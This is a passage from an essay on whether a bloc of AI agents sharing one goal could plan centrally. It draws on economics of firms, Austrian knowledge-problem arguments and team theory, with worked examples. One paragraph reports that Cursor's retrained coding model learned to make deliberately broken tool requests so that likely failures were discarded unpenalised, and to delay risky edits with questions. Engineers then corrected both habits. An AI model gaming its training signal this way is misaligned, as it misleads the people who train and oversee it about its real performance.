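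Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point out that American retail has become more concentrated. The four largest retailers had less than 15 per cent of sales in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Other studies they cite found that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

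The two company histories are good evidence that a centre can take over routine decisions when tills already record the relevant facts. They are weaker evidence about AI, since both systems are decades older than today's models, and weaker still about knowledge that no machine records. The concentration figures are less convincing than the histories because they measure firms' sales rather than who makes the decisions, and a retailer can grow because it buys more cheaply. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves call the figures consistent with their theory and warn that past trends may not predict the effects of more capable AI.

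In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb interpreted some of the same evidence the opposite way. He pointed out that the people at headquarters often have the tacit knowledge. A franchise's head office knows how to run marketing and supply chains, while a manual already covers many local decisions. AI could give a restaurant owner the head office's skills and make the head office unnecessary. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that one person will run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite this as a sign of centralisation, but Goldfarb thought it could equally be a sign of radical decentralisation.

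For a bloc, this means AI improves the units as well as the centre. If the agent at the port has all of headquarters' skills, headquarters has less reason to decide for it. But the port agent still can't see what is happening at the other ports, so the gains from coordination remain.

### Limits that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept

Some knowledge may remain hard to transfer for a long time. Models learn common patterns well but can fail in rare situations, where data is scarce and mistakes are often most dangerous. Radiologists, for example, have experience with unusual cases that a model may hardly have seen. People could also keep an advantage in reading faces or handling objects. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this advantage to shrink, and they note that it conflicts with their starting assumption that AI can do all human cognitive work. In a bloc whose local agents are also AIs, a local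 agent may be no better than the centre at recognising a rare fault, but it will still see the fault first.

Distance is a more lasting limit, since a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect contracts between machines to remain incomplete, because nobody can list every situation in advance, and faster machines create new situations faster. They conclude that AI agents in different places may need residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover. A bloc's agents need only permission to act when something unforeseen happens, not a right they could enforce against headquarters.

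They guess that such cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy, but add that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods. Neither claim comes from the model, which includes no delays or surprises.

### Patel's firm of copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further in a 2025 essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, written with help from the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagined Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" would keep sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learned. It could learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision that a copy took part in, whereas today's Pichai sees filtered reports.

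Shulman's superorganisms could delete copies without losing what those copies had learned if the centre absorbed it. Patel listed three ways to absorb it: written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal states, and changes to the central model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. He expected "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" and thought firms would probably become much larger, though the market would still test their plans from outside.

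Patel gave this picture only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right. He also weakens it in a footnote, suggesting that copies might do better to keep communicating in short messages, because compressing what they know forces them to work out what matters.

Copying an AI passes on its tacit knowledge at once, whereas a skilled engineer takes years to train a successor. Separate owners can copy their AIs too, but they would hesitate to share everything their copies had seen with a rival. Agents in a bloc have no such secrets from each other. The benefit depends on how well they can pool their knowledge, and current systems provide some evidence on each of Patel's three methods for doing so.

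### Pooling written notes

The simplest method is a shared memory in which agents leave notes for each other. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that serve different users. In one test, agents for 20 simulated users had to choose the right steps on real websites. Each agent had notes from other sites but none from the site it was tested on, which another user's agent already knew. Access to the shared notes raised the success rate by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. With one model, it rose from 43 to 47 per cent.

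Sharing added 1.3 points when an agent's own notes covered about half of the sites, and nothing when they covered nearly all of them. This fits the idea that pooling helps by moving local knowledge, though the gain was modest even at half coverage.

Hu and colleagues also tried pooling every user's preferences, and average success was lower than when each agent saw only its own user's preferences. Some agents applied another user's preference even though the notes were labelled and the agents had been told not to. A bloc doesn't have users with conflicting wishes, but it could make a similar mistake with facts. A note that the north crane sticks in cold weather is useful at one port and misleading at all the others. Sharing also spread bad notes. When the researchers built the memory from the agents' own attempts instead of human demonstrations, agents that shared notes lost 5.9 points, compared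 with 1.5 for agents that didn't.

A memory that only added entries grew to more than 460 and did worse than one of at most 40 that the system kept revising. *Learning to Share* (2026) reports a similar result for teams of agents working in parallel on the same task. Sharing every step was inefficient, so a trained controller chose which steps to store. These teams got better results in much less time than teams without a shared memory. So even agents with the same task need a way to decide what to share, and in a large bloc that decision would itself require knowledge of what the others are doing.

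### Passing internal states

Patel's second method exists in laboratories. When a language model reads a text, it stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to process the text again. One agent can hand this cache to another instead of writing a message. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes how to attach one agent's cache to another's, an approximation that holds if both run on the same model parameters. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), four agents made from the same model work in sequence. The first three pass on only cache data, and the fourth puts the result into words.

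Passing a cache directly from one model to another could preserve details that a written message would omit. Copies of one model have an advantage because their internal states already match, but this advantage may not last. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) describes a translator trained to convert between the caches of different models. On three tests similar to its training data, passing a cache from a Mistral model to a Qwen model worked better than passing text. Separate owners with different AIs could therefore use the method too, if they were willing.

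The four-agent system is also much smaller than a firm. Each agent adds its own memory to everything it inherited, so the total grows with every agent. A million agents couldn't pass on everything this way and would again have to choose what to leave out.

### Changing the central model

The closest match to mega-Sundar is already a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor retrains its programming model on users' responses. Many copies of the model work for customers, the company turns billions of tokens from these interactions into a training signal, and an updated model replaces the old one as often as every five hours. In an earlier post, Cursor said that most providers released new models only every few months. In a comparison with live users, the share of the model's edits that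 stayed in customers' code rose by 2.3 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1 per cent.

The updates also taught the model bad habits. It learned to make deliberately broken requests to its tools on tasks it was likely to fail, because the system discarded those examples and so never penalised them. At another point it put off risky edits by asking questions. The engineers noticed and corrected both habits. A bloc that learned this way would face the same danger, because a training signal can measure a goal badly even when every copy shares that goal.

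Jackson and colleagues write that the training signal is noisy and needs large batches to show progress. Such training is good at picking up what thousands of copies encounter repeatedly, but it is a poor way to report that a particular steamer is leaving half empty tonight, and a five-hour delay may be too long anyway. A bloc would have to send facts like that as messages. Cursor's customers are separate people and firms, so owners with different aims can already pool some experience through a common supplier.

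Bringing what specialist models have learned back into one model is harder than updating a single general model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, then using more than ten of them as teachers for a single model, which learned to imitate them. The developers chose this method, called distillation, to avoid the loss of performance that often comes from combining the experts' weights directly. In the experiments in *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026), for example, accuracy fell as the researchers merged more separately trained updates into one model.

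*ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a small model trained in turn on mathematics, web search, customer service for online shops, and following instructions. Learning customer service cut the model's search score from 45 to 15 and its mathematics score from 23 to 6. After the last stage, distillation from earlier versions of the model restored most of what it had lost, but slightly lowered its customer-service score. Averaging the weights of those versions helped search less and cut the main customer-service score from 30 to 12. A larger model might have more room for different skills, and DeepSeek's developers found distillation good enough for a major release. But they were combining about ten expert models trained for the purpose, not a million copies that had each learned something different at work.

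In tests by Wang and colleagues, the method that did best overall merged the specialists only partly. It gave one shared model a small add-on for each skill and a router that picks the right add-on for each task. A bloc could do the same with its ports and factories and leave much of what each agent has learned where it is, but the router would then have to pick the right agent out of a million.

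## The case that no centre can hold the knowledge a market uses

Picking the right agent out of a million only helps if one of them already has the knowledge the task needs. Economists of the Austrian school, the tradition of Mises and Hayek, doubt that a planner can count on this, for three reasons. Much knowledge is tacit, so people can't fully write it down. Much knowledge also doesn't exist until rivals act on different guesses. And a planner has to predict people who change their behaviour in response to the plan.

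Mises and Hayek were writing about human planners. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026), which restates the theory as axioms and theorems, covers only "flesh-and-blood policy agents" and does not model an all-knowing one. A bloc of AI agents is neither human nor all-knowing, so the arguments may apply to it only in part.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

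The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* (2026) gives the example of a bank manager whose client asks for more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and his behaviour at earlier meetings. She experiences this as one impression and couldn't list the cues. If she sends only the client's accounts, headquarters won't learn what she noticed.

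For decades, programmers tried to write such expertise as rules in programs called expert systems. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that these systems failed because some knowledge is impossible to write down, not because there was too much to write down.

However, an AI's skills can be copied without being written down, as in Patel's imagined firm. Polanyi argued that lessons in the theory of the motorcar can't replace a driver's skill. That is still true, but self-driving cars have learned to drive, and their maker can copy the skill to every car. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which is roughly an internal structure that functions as a rule.

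AI can also work out some of what human experts can't explain. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on maths tutoring. Other researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their account into a guide to answering pupils' mistakes. Cho and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write another guide from 320 tutoring conversations, which included replies by novices and experts. They showed the guides to people who had never tutored maths and asked them to reply to pupils' mistakes.

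On a ten-point scale, novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below experts. The experts' own guide reduced the gap to 0.43 points, and the guide based on conversations closed it, within the margin of error. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations did no better than the experts' guide, so the gain came from the conversations, which showed what experts did.

But the replies improved mostly in how caring they were. The guide told tutors to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement. The replies weren't significantly more useful than those based on the experts' guide, and GPT-4o also did the grading. The model had found something that experts did but hadn't stressed when they explained their work, something that was much easier to put into words than the bank manager's impression.

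The Cosmos Institute objects that more data will never capture everything, because someone has to decide what to record. A bank may keep a transcript of a meeting but no record of the handshake. This is a good objection to training a model on a bank's files, but it is weaker if the bank manager is an agent in the bloc, because the bloc can then copy whatever the manager perceived and learned.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports a similar argument by Collins and Thorne, who think that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly through conversations in small expert groups that language models can't access. A bloc could record such conversations if the experts were its own agents. It might have no access to human experts' conversations, but AIs with separate owners would have the same problem.

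Hayek later made a point that is harder to answer. He wrote in 1979 that people discover what they know only when they face a problem where it helps, so they may never be able to pass all of it on (quoted in Kirzner 1984, *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*). The same could be true of the agent at the port. Headquarters could question a copy of the agent without interrupting work at the port, but it would have to think of the right questions.

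Combining what different copies have learned is also still difficult, so the argument from tacit knowledge gives a bloc good reason to leave many decisions to local agents, but no reason to give those agents different owners.

### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Copying can't supply knowledge that no agent has. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture translated in 2002, Hayek pointed out that nobody would hold a race or a poetry contest if they already knew who would win. He thought economic competition was likewise useful because it reveals facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused, including which goods are worth making and how scarce they are. In textbook models of competition, everyone knows these facts from the start.

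Hayek conceded that a market produces less than a computer could if someone entered all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire. But he knew of no way to collect that knowledge, and he thought it unfair to judge markets against an ideal that nobody can reach.

The economist Israel Kirzner explained why a planner can't find all the knowledge it lacks by searching. In his example, a man goes to some trouble to find a telephone number. The number may already be on a list beside his telephone, or the person he wants to call may be in the same room, or may be the wrong person to ask. He can't search for these facts because he doesn't know he lacks them. A central planner is in a worse position, because the missing facts could be anywhere in the economy.

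Kirzner thought markets reduce this kind of ignorance because mistakes create profits. Suppose a tool sells for $5 in one town and $8 in the next because nobody has compared the prices. The first person to notice can buy it in the first town and sell it in the second. Kirzner called the ability to notice such opportunities alertness, and he thought the prospect of profit encourages it. *The Economic Calculation Debate* (1988) argues that Mises and Hayek came to see markets this way only gradually, as replying to Lange forced them to explain what his theory left out.

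Don Lavoie built a history of the planning debate around the same idea in *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985). In a passage quoted on the blog Austrian Capital Theory, he wrote that Marxists condemned rivalry and Austrians thought it necessary, while market socialists either assumed it away or overlooked its consequences. Managers in Lange's scheme must all accept the official price of steel, so none of them can bet that it is wrong. In a 1986 paper quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2022), Lavoie also argued that there are almost endless technically possible ways to make a product, and that without prices planners would find an economical one "only by the most bizarre accident".

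Rivalry also produces many failures. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, report that about 40 per cent of new consumer products fail, and that only half of American businesses founded in 2012 survived five years. They argue that markets still do better than planning because losses shut down failing businesses quickly. They think AI makes data much easier to collect but still can't match a market, partly because politicians would choose the planner's goals. This problem doesn't arise in a bloc that already has one goal, but the bloc would still need a way to shut down what fails.

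Martinelli goes further in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, arguing that no AI could make central planning work. Martinelli distinguishes three kinds of agent, those that only act on their surroundings, such as thermostats, those that work out how to reach a given goal, and those that set new goals. Entrepreneurs set new goals and, according to Martinelli, AI can't. A planned economy would therefore lack the agents that drive a market, however good its AI was.

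Martinelli's argument is less convincing for a bloc than for a government. It requires a planner to give each person in a town the exact car they would have chosen in a free market, whereas the bloc only has to serve its own goal. Its agents need new ideas about products and methods, but only as means to the goal they already have. Martinelli also sets aside decentralised planning with AI, which is how a large bloc would probably work.

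### Separate owners or separate guesses

The Cosmos Institute uses the Walkman, Sony's portable cassette player, as an example of knowledge that only action could create. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. But Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and he launched the Walkman in 1979 although the rest of the company objected. Once it was on sale, people wanted it, partly because they could see what it was.

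The Walkman is a good example of Hayek's point, but also of discovery inside one company. Morita could test his guess without owning a rival firm because he had the authority to overrule his colleagues. Buyers outside Sony then decided whether he was right.

Hayek claimed in his lecture that an organisation can use only the knowledge of the people who manage it. But if headquarters lets the agent at the port act on its own judgement, that agent's knowledge also affects what the organisation does. Gmeiner and Harper grant that a large firm can succeed with considerable central direction if its employees have the right incentives, even though they don't own it.

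An independent owner also loses money on a wrong guess, and so has a reason to be careful. The bloc's agents don't need this reason, since they care about any loss to the shared goal. They may even be more careful than an owner who can go bankrupt and leave creditors with part of the loss.

Producing different guesses in the first place is harder for the bloc. Suppose each way of thinking has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a certain product. The chance that at least one of twenty owners who think independently finds it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, while for twenty copies that all think alike it is still 5 per cent.

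Separate owners lose this advantage if they all use the same AI. Daron Acemoglu warned in Project Syndicate in 2023 that a large share of humanity could get its information from one model. He also doubted that any language model could replace a market, because Hayek's argument was about creating information as well as using it. But if twenty owners ask the same model what to make, they may create no more information than twenty copies of it in a bloc.

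A bloc could train several different models, give each its own budget, and let them disagree about how to reach the goal. It would then have to fund some ideas that most of its agents expect to fail. In a market, an entrepreneur needs to convince only one investor. Loyal agents could agree to set aside, say, 5 per cent of their resources for unpopular ideas, since they would all gain if one idea worked, but it is less clear whether they would choose good ones.

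Kirzner's argument about alertness leaves a similar doubt. He admitted that we know very little about how profits attract entrepreneurs' attention. If they do so mainly by showing where something is out of balance, an internal price could do the same for an agent that keeps no profit. If they do so because people notice more when they stand to get rich, the effect may not carry over to AI agents.

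Hayek thought nobody could measure how well competition discovers facts, because that would require knowing all the facts there were to find. He thought the best available evidence was that societies with competition had done better than those without it. But planned economies also had managers who hid their capacity and workers with little reason to work hard, so nobody can tell from their record how much they lost from a lack of discovery, which is the only part of the loss that a bloc might share.

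### A plan that changes what it predicts

The Cosmos Institute's last argument is that a planner has no fixed economy to measure. People's wants and expectations depend on what they buy, what others do and what the planner does, so a plan changes the economy it describes. Gmeiner and Harper similarly argue that an early error can spread, because each plan leads to new production and consumption, and the resulting data goes into the next plan.

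Better AI could make people's reactions to a plan harder to predict, even for a planner with a much better model, because the people would have much better models too. If every company and household had an AI that studied the plan and adjusted within seconds, last year's data would be a poor guide to how they would react this year.

But a forecast can be right even when people react to it. Suppose headquarters announces that *f* lorries will use the coast road tomorrow. Independent drivers avoid the road if they expect it to be busy, so suppose that 120 − *f*/2 lorries use it. If headquarters announces 120, only 60 turn up. If it announces 60, then 90 turn up. But if it announces 80, then 80 turn up and the forecast is right. Headquarters can find this number if it knows how drivers respond, but their response will change when they learn something new or install better software.

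A separate haulage company has the same difficulty, because it has to predict what its customers and rivals will do, and the rivals may try to mislead it. The economist Leonid Hurwicz made this reply in more general terms in a comment published with Kirzner's 1984 article. He agreed that people often act on false beliefs, but wrote that this difficulty "arises for everyone, not just for planners". He accepted that planners make additional errors when they receive distorted information, but Hayek had already described that problem in 1945.

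A bloc can predict its own lorries more easily because it can tell them which road to take. It can also ask their agents what they would do under a different plan and believe the answers. But if those agents are as capable as headquarters, headquarters may not be able to predict their decisions without doing as much thinking as they do. With a million agents, it would usually make more sense to ask them or let them decide.

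The bloc still has to predict how customers, rivals and anyone else outside it will react. If it takes over more of the economy, fewer of the reactions it has to predict come from outsiders. The argument about prediction is therefore weakest for a bloc that owns nearly everything, which is the case where Mises's argument about missing prices is strongest.

### Firms as planned economies

Some modern socialists answer the Austrians by pointing to large companies. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that companies such as Walmart and Amazon already plan on the scale of national economies, since their departments mostly don't trade with each other. If these companies can plan so much with current technology, Phillips and Rozworski see no reason why a democratic society couldn't plan more.

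The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell propose to calculate such a plan by counting goods in physical units, keeping accounts in labour time, and balancing the plan through repeated rounds of calculation. Suppose a unit of coal takes 0.2 units of steel to produce, a unit of steel takes 0.5 units of coal, and households want 100 units of coal. Producing that coal takes 20 units of steel, which take another 10 units of coal, which take another 2 units of steel, and so on. Each round adds a tenth as much coal and steel as the one before, so the totals soon settle at about 111 units of coal and 22 of steel.

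This method stays fast with many more goods, because most industries directly use only a few of the others' products. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, ran ninety rounds for a simulated network of 2,600 industries in about 0.008 seconds.

Fernández Salguero also compared a simulated planner with two simulated markets in economies of 150 industries. The planner did better in every economy. Its average loss, a score that combines shortages, inequality, pollution and other harms, was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the basic market and 0.27 for an improved one. But in a typical simulation about 40 per cent of industries had no firm, and new firms couldn't enter. The planner also knew exactly which inputs each industry needed. Fernández Salguero warns that the results don't show that planning is better in reality. They are especially weak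 evidence about discovery, because neither the planner nor the firms could invent anything.

Lavoie's main objection to such calculations was that they assume planners already have the knowledge they would need to discover. Earlier socialists had proposed tables listing the value of each input. In a passage from *Rivalry and Central Planning* quoted by Econlib (2012), Lavoie replied that planning is easy if the tables already contain the knowledge that competitive bidding puts into prices. The same objection applies to the coal and steel example, which assumes that someone has already found the best way to make steel. Gmeiner and Harper add that Cockshott and Cottrell's models include little about incentives or innovation. A bloc can do without the incentives because its agents share one goal, but it still needs innovation.

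Kirzner answers the example of large companies by describing each as an island of planning in a market. A company grows as long as planning saves more than the company loses by giving up market discovery, and competition between companies of different sizes shows at what size this stops being true. Murray Rothbard, another Austrian economist, applied a similar argument to a single company that owned everything.

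Hurwicz thought Kirzner hadn't proved that competition leads to the best company size, because a company can also grow to gain monopoly power. The size of human companies may also be a poor guide to how much a bloc could plan. If Williamson was right that conflicting incentives keep firms small, a bloc whose agents share one goal could plan on a larger scale before scattered knowledge became the limit. Walmart shows that planning can work on a very large scale even when employees don't fully share the company's goal. But it mostly plans how to move and sell goods that other companies have chosen to develop, so its success is much better evidence about distribution than about discovery.

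## What agents that agree on everything still have to pay for

Dai expected information problems to cause only small losses among agents with one goal, and Shah doubted it, but neither had a way to measure the losses. Economists have had one since Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner published *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). A team problem is a decision problem in which several agents share one objective but hold different information. Nobody in a team has a reason to lie or shirk, so anything the team loses compared with a single all-knowing decider comes from information problems.

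### Two warehouses and a lorry

Suppose two warehouses in the bloc share a lorry, and each needs a delivery time. Warehouse 1 would do best with a delivery at θ₁ and warehouse 2 with one at θ₂, both in hours after noon. These ideal times vary from day to day. They are independent of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the bloc schedules the deliveries at a₁ and a₂, its loss is

(a₁ − θ₁)² + (a₂ − θ₂)² + λ(a₁ − a₂)².

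The first two terms are the penalties for delivering to each warehouse at the wrong time. The last is the penalty for keeping the driver waiting between deliveries, weighted by λ. We start with λ = 1.

If headquarters knows neither ideal time, its best option is to schedule both deliveries for noon. The driver never waits, but each warehouse loses θ², which averages 1, so the total expected loss is 2.

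Each warehouse now chooses its own time, knowing only its own θ. Warehouse 1 expects the other delivery at noon on average, so its best choice is a₁ = θ₁/(1 + λ), which for λ = 1 is halfway between noon and its ideal time. Each warehouse then misses its ideal by θ/2, which adds 1/4 to the expected loss, or 1/2 for the pair. The gap between the deliveries is (θ₁ − θ₂)/2, which adds another 1/2, for a total expected loss of 1.

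If whoever decides knows both facts, the best schedule is a₁ = (2θ₁ + θ₂)/3 and a₂ = (θ₁ + 2θ₂)/3. Each of the three terms then equals (θ₁ − θ₂)²/9. Since (θ₁ − θ₂)² averages 2, the total averages 2/3. More information cannot remove this remaining total, because the warehouses need the lorry at different times.

Full information therefore reduces the loss by 4/3, from 2 to 2/3, and local knowledge alone achieves three quarters of that. The share is smaller when the two decisions must fit together closely. For general λ, the expected loss is 2λ/(1 + λ) when each warehouse acts alone and 2λ/(1 + 2λ) when they pool their facts. With λ = 4 these are 1.6 and about 0.89, so acting alone achieves 36 per cent of the possible reduction.

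### Facts that are out of date

Headquarters rarely has today's facts. Suppose it knows an earlier value of each θ, and today's value is ρ times the earlier one plus news that nobody could have foreseen. If the variance stays at 1, ρ is the correlation between the old value and the new one. Headquarters' best guess captures ρ² of the variation in θ, so it gets ρ² of the benefit of full information. For λ = 1 its expected loss is

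2 − (4/3)ρ².

This is less than 1, the loss from local decisions, only if ρ² is above 3/4, or ρ above about 0.87. For λ = 4 the loss is 2 − (10/9)ρ², which is less than the local loss of 1.6 if ρ is above 0.6. If the correlation falls by 5 per cent an hour, headquarters should stop giving orders based on facts more than about three hours old in the first case and ten in the second. The more the decisions have to fit together, the older headquarters' facts can be before local decisions do better.

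In related work on two-person teams, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont found that centralisation is better when one member has much better information and poor coordination does a lot of harm. The statistician Cosma Shalizi cites their work in his notebook entry *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*

But agents that trust each other don't have to choose between central orders and local decisions. Headquarters can send the old facts to both warehouses. Each works out the same joint schedule from them and then adjusts its own delivery by 1/(1 + λ) of whatever has changed locally since. For λ = 1 the loss is 1 − ρ²/3, which is lower than under either of the other arrangements unless the old facts are worthless or perfectly up to date. With ρ = 0.8, the expected losses are:

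| Who decides, and with which facts | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, with no facts | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Headquarters, with old facts | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Each warehouse, with its own current fact | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Each warehouse, with its own current fact and everyone's old facts | 0.79 | 1.14 |
| Anyone, with all current facts | 0.67 | 0.89 |

So a bloc benefits from circulating information even when the information is too old to justify central orders. This is easy with two warehouses, but with a million units no agent can read everyone's old facts, and someone has to summarise them.

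### What honesty is worth in the same example

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) uses the same loss function, with each unit bearing half the loss from a mismatch. Its messages are instant and free, but the managers care more about their own units than about the whole. A manager whose ideal time is two o'clock will ask for something later, because headquarters will move the delivery earlier as a compromise. Headquarters can't take such requests at face value, so it learns only roughly what each unit needs.

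A greater need for coordination makes this worse under central control, because headquarters compromises more and managers exaggerate more to compensate. When the managers decide for themselves, the same need makes them more honest with each other, since both want to avoid a mismatch. Alonso and colleagues conclude that decentralisation can be better even when coordination is extremely important, provided the managers' interests are close enough.

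The example shows how much loss this dishonesty causes. If both managers care only about their own units and λ = 1, the expected loss in the model's most informative equilibrium is about 0.77 when headquarters decides and 0.82 when the managers do. Loyal managers would report truthfully, and the loss would be 2/3 whoever decided. Alonso and colleagues note that all organisational structures perform equally well when managers are loyal. Their reasons for preferring one structure to another therefore don't apply to a bloc, which has to base the choice on delay and limited capacity.

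With a headquarters in charge, loyalty saves about 0.10, while being able to exchange current facts saves loyal agents 0.33, the difference between 1 and 2/3. For λ = 4, the two figures are 0.13 and 0.71. In this example, a bloc would gain more from good communication than from its shared goal, and selfish managers who can talk instantly do better than loyal ones who can't talk at all. However, the model understates what a shared goal is worth, because it includes losses from exaggeration but not from shirking, haggling or distorted investment.

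Human firms have also found ways to share facts without centralizing decisions. In 1923 Alfred Sloan of General Motors set up a committee in which engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas while each division kept control of its own work. Sloan later wrote that the committee mostly passed information "from one to all".

### Why the centre's facts are old

Even if messages travel instantly, reading them takes time. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as processors of limited capacity and asked how few an organisation needs to reach a decision within a given delay. The managers have no private aims, so the model fits a bloc well.

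Suppose headquarters wants the best of N proposed projects, and a manager can compare one project with the best so far in one step. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) explains the fastest arrangement in detail. P managers each take an equal share of the projects and find the best one in it. Then half of the managers pass their winners to the other half, who compare them with their own, and this repeats until one project remains. The whole process takes N/P + log₂P steps.

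One manager choosing among 1,024 projects needs 1,024 steps. Thirty-two managers need 32 + 5 = 37 steps, 256 need 12, and 512 need 11. Going from 512 managers to 1,024 saves nothing, because the extra round of comparisons takes up the step saved by giving each manager one project instead of two. In a flat organisation, where everyone reports to one head, extra staff can make the choice slower. It takes 64 steps with 32 subordinates and 514 with 512, because the head has to read 512 reports.

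Loyal managers also make mistakes. Schulte and Grüner assume that a manager comparing two projects has some chance of picking the worse one, and they find that Radner's arrangement gives the best decisions as well as the fastest. If that chance is 1 per cent, a single manager who works through all 1,024 projects ends up with the best one only about 10 per cent of the time, because the best project may have to win hundreds of comparisons. With 512 managers, it has to win only ten, and it is chosen about 90 per cent of the time. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, which they may not be among copies of one AI.

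The remaining delay grows slowly with the number of projects. Each doubling adds about one step, so a million projects take only about 21 steps. Whether that is too long depends on how much the world changes in that time.

### How large a group should decide together

Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, use a merger to show the effect of this delay. Suppose 1,024 firms each have to choose the better of two projects. They can all do so in one step. If they merge to pick the best 1,024 of all 2,048 projects, they will probably choose better ones, but the choice takes more than ten steps and so rests on older facts. However many managers an organisation hires, any one decision can draw on only a limited number of recent facts, a general constraint that Van Zandt and Radner call an "iron law of delay".

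The merged firm could leave each choice to the unit that made it before, but then it would choose no better than the separate firms did. Van Zandt and Radner define a firm by joint decisions, so two farmers who work their land together with one large tractor count as one firm even if each still owns a farm. Van Zandt and Radner's limits on firm size are therefore limits on how many units should decide together, and a bloc can contain any number of groups that each decide jointly.

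Larger firms also have informational advantages. Unexpected rises in demand in one market partly cancel falls in another, and what a firm learns in one market may help it forecast demand in the rest. Van Zandt and Radner found that whether these advantages outweigh the disadvantages of size depends on what the firm is forecasting. If the only predictable part of demand is a trend common to all markets, a larger firm always does better, because it can forecast the trend as a small firm would and use that forecast in every market. If each market changes in its own way, using more recent facts about one market means using fewer about another, and growth can eventually make decisions worse.

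A large organisation can reduce the delay by delegating. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, considers an office that divides a resource among shops whose needs keep changing. With 1,024 shops, a single office uses facts that are 14 steps old. If the organisation instead has 32 divisions of 32 shops, each division can divide its share using facts only 9 steps old. If the correlation between old facts and present ones falls by 5 per cent a step, it is about 0.63 after 9 steps and 0.49 after 14. The centre's allocation among the divisions gets worse, because it uses facts 18 steps old. Delegating adds only about 4 per cent to the arithmetic.

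Delegation changes how large a hierarchy should be. In *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (Van Zandt 2002), delay alone does not limit a hierarchy's size. Putting two independent hierarchies under a common office always improves the allocation a little, because the office can shift resources between them and leave the rest to the levels below. But the office also costs something to run, and in a large enough hierarchy its information is so old that its decisions are worth less than that cost. The same reasoning applies to a bloc, which pays for computing instead of wages.

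In Van Zandt's model, the value of an office's information is proportional to bᴸ, where L is the information's age in steps and b, between 0 and 1, is higher when the world changes more slowly. Combining reports from a million units adds about twenty steps to the age of the central office's information. Over those steps, the information keeps about 36 per cent of its value if b is 0.95, but only about a millionth if b is 0.5. A central office might therefore be worthwhile for deciding where to build power stations but useless for deciding which lorry to load next.

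Faster processing allows larger hierarchies in this model, while a faster-changing environment makes the best hierarchies smaller and more decentralised. If both speed up by the same factor, information is as stale as before relative to the pace of change, but costs less to process. AI could speed up processing, the environment, or both. Cranes don't wear out faster when AI monitors them, so faster agents should make central control of physical operations easier. But if the bloc's rivals and customers also use AI, their demands and prices may change faster too. Van Zandt and Radner suggested that something similar could have happened with earlier information technology, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues had linked to smaller firms in 1994.

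### Planning together with different observations

Combining facts takes time, and the agents must also compute a plan for using them, which can be much harder for several agents than for one. Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved this in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) for agents that receive the same reward but make different observations as the world changes.

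Suppose two agents each choose between two actions three times, and each sees one of two signals between choices. A complete plan for one agent has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible plans for each agent and 16,384 pairs of plans. With five choices there are more than four quintillion pairs, and with ten the number of pairs has 616 digits. The planner can't find the best plan for each agent separately, because what the first should do depends on what the second will do after seeing signals the first never sees.

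Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint plan over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. This puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case of this planning problem in time that grows only as a power of the case's size. Unlike many results about hard problems, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

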